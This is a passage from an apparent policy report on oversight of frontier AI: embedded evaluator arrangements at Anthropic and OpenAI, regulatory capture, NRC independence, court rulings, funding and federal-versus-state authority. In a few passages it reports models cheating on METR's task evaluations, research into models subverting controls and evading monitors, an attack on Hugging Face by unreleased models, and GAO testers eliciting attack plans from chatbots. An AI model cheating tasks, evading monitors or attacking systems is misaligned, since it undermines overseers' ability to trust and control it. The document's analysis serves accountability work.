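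How evaluators should be paid is less settled. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. It is discussing pilots that METR and other nonprofits would partly fund themselves. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for similar work, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

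METR's earlier reviews show why access matters. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used an internal report. The terms of their access let Anthropic veto or redact anything, though it did neither. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. According to 春夏冬, however, they credited this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards, and doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Examples in the internal report also convinced them that the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

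More access also brought more redaction. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators state their main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much is missing, but they still have to take the reasoning on trust. The assessment's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which is broader than the fixed categories it had announced three weeks earlier.

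*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted METR. The criticisms METR has published since then are evidence against the suspicion that these ties would make it lenient towards Anthropic. However, Anthropic could still revoke METR's authority, and only a law could prevent that.

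### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's plan in September by promising outside evaluators the same employee-level access. The agreements that followed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, are narrower. Each assessor has one subject:

- Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their controls, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
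- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks). It sets its own priorities within that run. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, has only preliminary agreement.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December on the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
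- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but says the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which looks to him a lot like contract work. This matters for accountability because a contractor who helps engineers find bugs may make models safer without giving overseers any information.

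Transluce published its conditions in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no fee, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the individual assessors and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

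Two of the terms soften this. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take complaints directly to that committee, which is a real forum but is internal to OpenAI. The ban on publishing about internal models is harder to justify, because the attack on Hugging Face came from experimental models that OpenAI had not released.

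Apollo's agreement restricts a different source of evidence, conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The restriction guards against publishing office rumours as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over awkward testimony. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers who thought the whole programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised.

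### What bank examiners and nuclear inspectors can do

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom American bank supervisors station inside the largest banks, but the legal position of those examiners is very different. The supervisor chooses them, the bank can't remove them, and they can demand records that the bank would rather not show. Banks pay for much of this through compulsory fees, which don't depend on whether they like the findings. However, the public sees less of the examiners' work than of METR's, because examiners' findings are generally confidential.

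Resident nuclear inspectors are a better model for publishing inspection findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started placing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its rules require operators to give inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees. The Commission publishes most inspection reports. It also reassigns resident inspectors, normally after seven years at most, so that they don't become too attached to a plant.

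| | METR at Anthropic | Bank examiners | Nuclear inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic and METR | Supervisor | Commission |
| Can the host end access? | Yes, subject to the contract | No | No |
| Who controls publication | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | Supervisor, which rarely publishes | Commission, which usually publishes |
| Power to impose consequences | None | Ratings, orders and fines, through the supervisor | Fines and shutdowns, through the Commission |

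Resident examiners may defer to the banks that host them even when they have legal authority over them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report drew on interviews with staff and described a culture in which examiners deferred to banks and feared speaking up. One interviewee said they had seen this deference take hold within three weeks of starting the job. Examiners depended on bankers' goodwill for information, so asking hard questions could make it harder to get answers later. These recollections help explain how the problem arises, but they come from one institution after a disaster, so they don't show how common it is.

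*Monitoring global supply chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, examined nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, and also when the supplier paid for the audit. The study is observational, so the first result could partly reflect real improvements at the factories, but both results are consistent with auditors being more lenient with people they know or depend on.

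Honest residents can still look in the wrong place. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about 6 billion dollars on trades by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that around a hundred examiners worked inside the bank at the time and that none was assigned to that office. OpenAI's agreements carry the same risk, since METR's first assessment covers one training run and Transluce's covers one set of tests.

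The most useful protection is to pair resident assessors, who know the company, with visiting ones. The residents can tell the visitors where to look, and the visitors have no working relationship with the company to protect. Rotation also helps, but frontier AI has so few qualified assessors that replacing a team every year would lose much of what it had learned.

### The Gujarat experiment

Payment is easier to change than familiarity, and there is good experimental evidence on its effects. The Indian state of Gujarat has long required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits, and each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*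 (2013).

Researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat under new audit rules for two years, while the rest kept the old system. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

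Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more honestly when the factory did not choose and pay them, so incompetence can't explain the false reports.

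Pollution also fell, by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other factories. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations. Accurate reports gave factories a reason to clean up only because the regulator had the power to act on them. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audit scheme in 2015.

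The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed. Central payment would probably transfer best to AI. Developers could pay a compulsory levy into a fund from which a public body would hire assessors, so that no assessor would lose income by criticising a developer. The industry has the money for this. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least 1 billion dollars in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share alone would average at least 200 million dollars a year, about twenty times the budget of the federal AI testing centre.

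Random assignment transfers less well to frontier AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do much the same job. There are only a handful of frontier developers and perhaps as many capable assessors, so random draws would soon repeat the same pairings. They could also assign a specialist in biological weapons to a company whose main problem is rogue agents.

Small numbers weaken repeat checks as well. If a second team rechecks each report with probability $r$, an auditor who falsifies $k$ reports has at least one of them rechecked with probability

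$$1-(1-r)^k.$$

If a second team rechecks one report in five, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them rechecked. For an AI assessor who writes two misleading reports a year, the chance in that year is only 36 percent. Raising it to 90 percent would require rechecking about 68 percent of all reports.

Overseers can avoid this problem by randomising within the company. When an assessor judges thousands of transcripts of a model's behaviour, a second team could rejudge a random sample. A public body could also choose at random which training runs and internal uses to inspect, so that the developer couldn't steer assessors towards its best-run project.

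The bigger obstacle is that no measurement of AI is as dependable as a dust measurement. METR tried to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a human would need. The model often cheated, and the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Two honest teams could therefore disagree by a factor of over twenty, so a gap between their reports would show fraud only if they had agreed beforehand on how to count cheating.

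### Licensed verifiers, government testers and the December deadline

A government that can't test everything itself can license others to do it. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), and people now usually call the licensed bodies independent verification organisations. The government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum acceptable risk. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve that outcome. A developer then hires a licensed organisation, which writes the detailed tests, inspects the company and grants or withholds a certificate. The government audits the verifiers and can revoke their licences.

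This approach is attractive because a verifier can update a test without waiting for a legislature. Competition is supposed to produce better tests at lower cost, but it could also produce lenient ones, because developers pay the verifiers and can take their business elsewhere, as Gujarat's factories could. The danger grows if a certificate brings legal protection, because developers then gain more from an easy test. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, offered certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits.

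The expert report that California's governor commissioned proposes auditors licensed by the state. This would fix one of the weakest parts of SB 53, because a licensed auditor would answer to the state as well as to the developer. The state could set minimum access, forbid vetoes and withdraw the licence of an auditor that overlooked obvious problems. But the developer would still control the auditor's income unless the state also assigned the work or paid for it. Before the experiment in Gujarat, auditors falsified readings even though they had official approval.

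Government testers avoid this conflict, since no developer pays their salaries. But neither the American centre nor the UK AI Security Institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. They also depend on politicians, as the American centre's recent troubles suggest. Because these bodies are small, they would probably do more good by rechecking a sample of private assessors' work than by trying to repeat all of it. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

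Companies that signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. They have until 31 December 2026 to hire them, which is sooner than any new law could require. OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling the pledge, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. This shows how little the pledge requires, because the agreements let OpenAI decide who comes in, what they see and much of what they can publish.

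A hiring deadline can show only that a contract exists. The White House could make the deadline more informative with very little effort by asking each company to publish the contract's main terms: who pays, what is off limits, who can redact, and who can end the contract. Transluce already plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so the companies would not need to design a form.

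## Protecting the regulator from industry and political pressure

A public regulator with legal powers could inspect a training run and publish its findings without the developer's permission. Those powers would also give companies and politicians much more to gain from influencing it.

### How regulators come to favour an industry

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees. In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. A favourable rule can be worth a great deal of money to one company while costing each member of the public a few cents, so only the company lobbies. Capture can happen without bribery because regulators depend on companies for data, may hope to work for them later, and talk to them every week, but hear from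 the public mostly after something has gone wrong.

People are also too quick to conclude that a regulator has been captured, as Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They wanted critics to show what the public interest required, that policy had moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry had worked to bring this about. By that standard, a lenient rule alone is weak evidence of capture, because the regulator may honestly think the risk is small.

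Some of the better evidence of industry influence concerns regulators' job prospects. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents seemed to be of lower quality. But job prospects don't explain every case of leniency. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, and Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues reported in 2014 that the federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often. They found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The state examiners seemed to worry more about the local economy, and regulators in California, where most of the leading American AI labs are based, could easily have the same concern.

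### The Atomic Energy Commission and the split of 1974

Kornbluh reports that Adam Hamilton, a senator-elect from Kansas, wants an AI agency modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC exists because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had two conflicting jobs. Congress created the earlier commission in 1946 to run the government's nuclear programme. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors, and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe.

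The commission often protected the industry's reputation. In 1965 it had an updated study showing that a severe reactor accident could do much more harm than its published 1957 estimate suggested, but it withheld the update from the public until 1973. At long hearings on emergency cooling systems, which began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories said they had been pressured not to voice their doubts. By then a federal appeals court had ruled that the commission's environmental reviews did not meet legal requirements.

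Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The NRC took over safety in January 1975, and promotion went to what soon became the Department of Energy. Five commissioners with staggered five-year terms lead the NRC. The law let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than three can belong to the same party, as Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026) explains.

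Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission gave the United States a safety agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that was not responsible for promoting nuclear power. But most of its staff came from the old commission and kept its culture. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's work.

The split also did not stop the NRC from worrying about companies' costs. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year to check for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to spare the owner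 money. This case comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard.

The opposite complaint is that a pure safety regulator is too cautious, because the public blames it for accidents and gives it no credit for electricity. The White House's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, states that the government authorised 133 since-completed reactors between 1954 and 1978, and only a fraction of that number since. The timing is consistent with the complaint, but other things changed too. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, interviewed in *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing.

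### What changed at the NRC after 2025

The 1974 design put the promoter and the regulator in separate agencies, but the same president appointed the leaders of both. This weakness mattered little while presidents respected the NRC's independence.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant draft rules to the White House for review. Camacho reports that the president decides if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the reviewers can't agree. An order in May 2025 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. Three weeks later Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. The email dismissing Hanson gave no reason, but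 a White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025).

The Department of Energy also regained a role in safety decisions. Its officials sit on a steering board for the NRC's reform, and three serving officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. A rule the NRC adopted in October 2026 lets a company cite an earlier approval from the Energy or War Department as evidence that its reactor design is safe. The executive order calls for the NRC to review only new risks in such designs, not those the other departments have already addressed.

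Outside scrutiny has narrowed as well. Contested hearings should now finish in about a year, or six months for the simplest cases, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). A second rule limits the NRC's independent committee of reactor experts to novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports that change, and a focused committee may well do better work. But it matters a great deal whether the committee or the people it is supposed to check decide which issues are significant.

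Some of this came from Congress rather than the White House. In *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), an article reproduced by QOSHE, former NRC chair Stephen Burns notes that much of the speeding-up follows laws that Congress passed with support from both parties in 2019 and 2024. The 2024 law also made the NRC revise its mission statement, which since January 2025 has recognised a role in "enabling" nuclear technology (NRC, 2026). Congress thus restored a little of the promotional role it had removed from nuclear regulation fifty years earlier.

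It's too early to say whether reactors have become less safe, and White House control hasn't sped up every decision. The NRC's commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025, but the White House was still reviewing it in February 2026. The clearest loss so far is transparency. Draft rules now become public only after the White House and the NRC have agreed on them, so outsiders can't tell which changes came from engineers and which from politicians.

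### Trump v. Slaughter: who may fire a regulator

When Trump fired Hanson, the 1935 Supreme Court precedent *Humphrey's Executor* still allowed Congress to protect the heads of independent agencies from being fired without cause. The Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had fired its two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

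Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, bases his argument on accountability. He argues that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs officials to help carry out the laws. Those officials use the president's power, and the president can fairly take responsibility for them only if free to dismiss them. Voters then know whom to blame. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", an eighteenth-century version of the problem of many hands. Roberts also thinks agencies outside the president's control often end up serving Congress instead of gaining real independence.

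Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that accountability to the president is one of several constitutional values, along with continuity and impartial administration. Presidents already had considerable influence because they chose the chairs, shaped the budgets and could remove commissioners for misconduct. The Federal Trade Commission's priorities had shifted visibly from one administration to the next. Without protection from removal, she argued, the other safeguards fail, because a president can defeat a party-balance rule by firing everyone from the other party and can cut short a seven-year term at any time. She listed the NRC among the agencies now exposed.

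Roberts's chain satisfies only one part of Bovens's definition well, the consequence. A president who can dismiss a regulator at will doesn't have to ask for an explanation first or weigh the answer, and Hanson's dismissal involved neither. The next link, from the president to the voters, is weak for a subject like AI because an election every four years covers everything a president has done, and a second-term president can't stand again. Roberts is right that a protected commissioner who misses a danger doesn't face the voters either. But at-will removal mostly makes a regulator answerable to the president, and if legislators want an AI regulator to answer to anyone else, they now have to provide for that separately.

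### The Federal Reserve exception, and what remains open

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook* by five votes to four, and kept the protection against removal without cause for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to remove the governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Court held that a president must first give a governor notice and a chance to respond, and that judges can keep the governor in office while they review the case. The Court did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify removing her.

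The Court based the exception on history. Early Congresses had created two national banks that presidents did not fully control, and the Federal Reserve follows that tradition. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. An AI regulator has no eighteenth-century precedent, so its designers can't count on the same treatment, however strong the practical case for keeping politics out of safety tests.

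Legal protection against the removal of an agency's leaders now depends on whether the agency uses executive power. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) identifies three powers that the Court treated as executive: making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases in-house and suing in the government's name. Any effective AI regulator would probably need at least one of them. The legal protection of ordinary staff is less clear. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Court did not address civil-service protections, so even the job security of the engineers who run the tests could be challenged in court.

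### Judges now read the statute for themselves

Two years before *Slaughter*, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, a forty-year-old rule under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now have to decide for themselves what the statute means.

Suppose a law requires developers to take "adequate safeguards" against "serious" risks, and the regulator decides that these include an AI agent breaking into another company's servers. Under *Chevron*, a court would probably have upheld that definition. Today a developer can ask a judge to replace it. The change can also help the public, because a judge no longer has to defer when a regulator reads a safety duty so narrowly that it requires nothing.

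Agencies keep more discretion over technical facts, and Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define specific terms. An AI statute should list the terms the regulator may define and revise, such as the compute threshold at which duties begin. A broad instruction to keep AI safe would leave most of the important definitions to judges.

### Protections that survive

Leaders of regulatory agencies in the United States have mostly lost their protection from being removed by the president, so anyone designing an AI regulator there has to rely on safeguards that work even when the president chooses its leaders. Other countries can still give regulators fixed terms and allow removal only for cause, and they have good reason to do so.

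The American testing centre sits in the Commerce Department, the UK AI Security Institute in the ministry for science and technology, and the EU AI Office in the European Commission's digital department. All three parent bodies also have to help the AI industry grow, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear reactors. An agency responsible only for safety would at least make the trade-off between safety and growth visible, because those promoting the industry would have to argue with it in public.

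**Specific duties and deadlines.** A statute can order a regulator to test every model above a threshold, so that the regulator breaks the law if it leaves one untested. Kornbluh describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that would give federal agencies six months to publish AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. If an agency misses such a deadline, someone with standing can ask a court to enforce it. Kornbluh also wants default rules that take effect automatically.

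A deadline for approving products is much riskier. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved just before its review deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data, but the concern is plausible for AI too. A regulator that has to approve a model by a fixed date will probably do so even if the tests are incomplete. A safer law would extend the review in such cases, with written reasons.

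The Congressional Research Service suggests voting rules such as quorums and supermajorities. If a five-member commission needs four votes to act, the president's three appointees need support from the other party. But a president who dislikes regulation can fire members until the commission can't vote. The National Labor Relations Board, for example, lost its quorum for months after Trump fired a member in January 2025. Congress could avoid most of this problem by requiring four votes only for decisions that weaken a safety rule or exempt a company from one. A commission without enough members would then leave existing protections in place.

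Having several enforcers limits political pressure, because a president can't fire a state attorney general, a judge or a citizen with a right to sue. This was already a reason to let states enforce federal AI rules, and *Slaughter* strengthens it.

An AI tester could answer to Congress instead of the president. The Court contrasted the power to enforce the law with powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which Congress can hold. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, is led by an official who serves a 15-year term and whom only Congress can remove. The office already does some AI testing. Kornbluh reports that in November its investigators, posing as attackers, got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and a power-grid attack, each in under 12 hours. The office can't order a company to fix anything, and it would need a new law to test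 unreleased models. But it could test AI without a president's permission and tell legislators what the executive branch had missed.

A law could require the regulator to log its meetings with companies and publish its draft rules before and after White House review. Judges already strike down rules that an agency can't justify from the evidence before it. With both drafts in the record, they could see whether the changes were based on new evidence or only on politics.

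A self-regulatory body, run and funded by the industry, is a weaker substitute for a public regulator. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in 2026, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed, under the supervision of a federal agency that approves its rules. Frontier AI has no such federal law or agency, so for now a FINRA for AI would mostly enforce standards the industry had chosen for itself.

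### Staff, pay and the revolving door

A regulator also needs people who understand frontier models, and the companies it oversees can pay them several times a normal government salary. Congress has exempted bank and securities regulators from the standard federal pay scale, so there is a precedent for doing the same for an AI agency. The agency still couldn't match a frontier lab's pay, but it could narrow the gap enough to keep people who like the work.

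Rules on later employment are harder to get right. A long ban on joining any AI company would deter the recruits the agency needs, because for many of them those companies are nearly the whole job market. The evidence that patent examiners favoured the firms that later hired them points to a narrower rule. A law could bar staff, for perhaps two years, from joining a company whose models they had personally assessed. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, even this rule could make staff lose significant income, which is another reason to pay them well. Staff should also sell any shares in AI developers before they start.

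### How much money and how many people

The official bodies that oversee frontier AI are far smaller than a mature regulator such as the FDA. The UK and EU entries in this table are rounded figures that those bodies gave in 2025, and the FDA's total budget and staff numbers are from 2024. The figures for the American centre's budget and the FDA's spending on drugs come from Kornbluh.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Power over companies |
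|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (formerly CAISI) | About 10 million dollars | Money for about 40 people, at 250,000 dollars each | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 66 million pounds | More than 100 technical staff | None |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 | Can demand documents and model access; the Commission can fine |
| FDA | About 7 billion dollars, including 2.1 billion for drugs | About 19,000, before a cut of 3,500 announced in 2025 | Can refuse or withdraw approval of a drug |

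The FDA comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the FDA oversees thousands of products and an AI regulator might oversee ten companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a closer comparison. In 2024 it spent roughly $950 million and oversaw 94 working power reactors, or about $10 million per reactor, although some of that money went to other nuclear sites and materials. The American government therefore spends about as much on testing all of frontier AI as the NRC spends per reactor.

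The compulsory levy that could pay for assessors could also close this gap. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise about 68 million dollars a year from Anthropic alone, if the company's revenue continued at its third-quarter rate.

A regulator's independence depends partly on who controls its money. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it licenses, but it can spend only what Congress approves each year. Fees from drug companies pay for about two-thirds of the US Food and Drug Administration's work on drugs, and every five years the agency negotiates the fee programme's goals, including review times, with the industry. That gives companies regular influence over how fast the agency works. A levy with its rate fixed in statute would leave them less to bargain over.

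The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has the kind of independent funding that Kornbluh recommends for AI. It draws its money from the Federal Reserve, without a yearly vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, whom Trump had chosen, declined to ask for the next instalment. Congress later cut the maximum it could draw by almost half. An AI statute would therefore need to make the levy automatic and require the agency to spend it on a minimum amount of testing, so that a director who did nothing would be breaking the law.

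## Dividing authority among states, nations and international bodies

Even a well-funded regulator with secure legal powers covers only one territory, but people use the same few frontier models almost everywhere. Someone has to decide which choices about AI belong to a state, which to a national government, and which to several nations together.

In most cases, the main reasons to decide locally are that the harm from a bad decision would stay local and that people in different places disagree about the right answer. The main reasons to decide at a higher level are that the harm would cross borders or that only a few bodies have the expertise to judge.

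| Decision | Does the harm cross borders? | Do preferences differ? | Who has the expertise? | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to build a data centre | Mostly not | A lot | Local planners and utilities | City or state |
| How schools use chatbots | Little | A lot | Teachers and school boards | City or state |
| Whether a hiring tool discriminates | Sometimes | Somewhat | Labour and civil-rights agencies | State and national |
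| Whether a model helps people build biological weapons | Yes, worldwide | Little about the harm, more about acceptable risk | Developers and a few national testers | National, with shared results |
| Who must hear about a serious AI incident | Often | Little | The developer at first, then investigators | Common rules across countries |

The answers can conflict, as they do for hiring tools. The lower level should then normally keep the decision, because moving it up weakens accountability. Voters can remove a governor, but an international body answers to them only through their national governments.

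### Oates's theorem and its assumptions

The economist Wallace Oates formalised part of this reasoning in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. His decentralisation theorem compares two ways of supplying a public good, such as street lighting. Either each local government supplies the amount that is efficient for its own residents, or a central government supplies one uniform amount everywhere. The theorem states that local supply is always at least as efficient, because a uniform amount is too much for some places and too little for others.

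The result depends on several assumptions, and catastrophic AI risk breaks most of them:

- **The good affects only local residents.** If a model trained in California helps someone start a pandemic, most of the victims will live elsewhere. California would bear much of the cost of a strict rule and receive only a small part of the benefit.
- **Local governments can supply the good as cheaply as the centre.** Fifty state laboratories for frontier models would cost far more than one national laboratory and would probably do worse work, because specialists are scarce and some tests need classified information.
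- **Local governments choose what is efficient for their residents.** A state that fears losing a large employer may choose weaker rules than its residents want.
- **The centre must treat everyone alike.** This is often false, because a national law can set a minimum and let states go further.

A small model shows how much the first assumption matters. Suppose a safety rule of strictness $s$ costs a state $s^2/2$. It brings the state's own residents benefits of $a_i s$, where $a_i$ differs between states, and brings everyone else benefits of $Es$. A state that considers only its own residents chooses $s = a_i$, although $a_i + E$ would be best for the country. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $a_i$, the average losses compared with the ideal are

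$$L_{\text{local}} = \frac{E^2}{2}, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The best uniform rule therefore beats local rules whenever the spillover is larger than the spread in preferences ($E > \sigma$). If two states have $a_i$ of 2 and 6, then $\sigma = 2$. For chatbots in schools, $E$ is close to 0, so local rules lose almost nothing and a uniform rule loses 2. For help with biological weapons, $E$ might be 5, in which case local rules lose 12.5 and the uniform rule still loses 2.

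A national minimum can do better than either local rules or a uniform national rule when the spillover is moderate. With $E = 1$, local rules lose 0.5 on average and the uniform rule loses 2. A minimum of 3 loses 0.25, because it raises the lax state's standard and lets the cautious state keep its own. But the model assumes that a strict rule in one state does not impose costs on the others, and much of the American argument over state AI laws is about whether that is true.

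### What extra reviewers add

Dividing authority also lets one reviewer catch a danger that another misses. Suppose three governments review each new model independently, and each government misses 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe ones.

In a simple example, three reviewers judge each model independently. Each has a 0.2 probability of missing the danger in a dangerous model and a 0.1 probability of wrongly blocking a safe one. If any one reviewer can block a release, a dangerous model gets through only when all three miss the danger, with probability $0.2^3 = 0.008$, but a safe model is wrongly blocked with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$. If blocking takes a majority, a dangerous model gets through when at least two reviewers miss the danger, with probability $3(0.2)^2(0.8) + 0.2^3 = 0.104$.

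| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to block | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Majority rule misses fewer dangerous models than a single reviewer does, and wrongly blocks fewer safe ones. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, giving every reviewer a veto is better than majority rule only when missing a dangerous model does more than about 250 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. The harm from a pandemic would easily exceed that threshold, but the harm from a chatbot's poor shopping advice would not. It therefore makes sense to let any reviewer halt a model over catastrophic risks and to require broader agreement for milder ones.

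These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Let $c$ be the probability that all three rely on the same evidence or the same assumption, and so reach the same verdict. When any one can block, the chance of missing a danger becomes

$$c(0.2) + (1-c)(0.2)^3.$$

At $c = 0.25$ the reviewers miss 5.6 percent of dangerous models, and at $c = 0.5$ they miss 10.4 percent, thirteen times the rate for independent reviewers. They still wrongly block about 19 percent of safe ones. When reviewers share evidence, a veto system can therefore lose most of its protection against dangerous models without greatly reducing the number of safe models it blocks.

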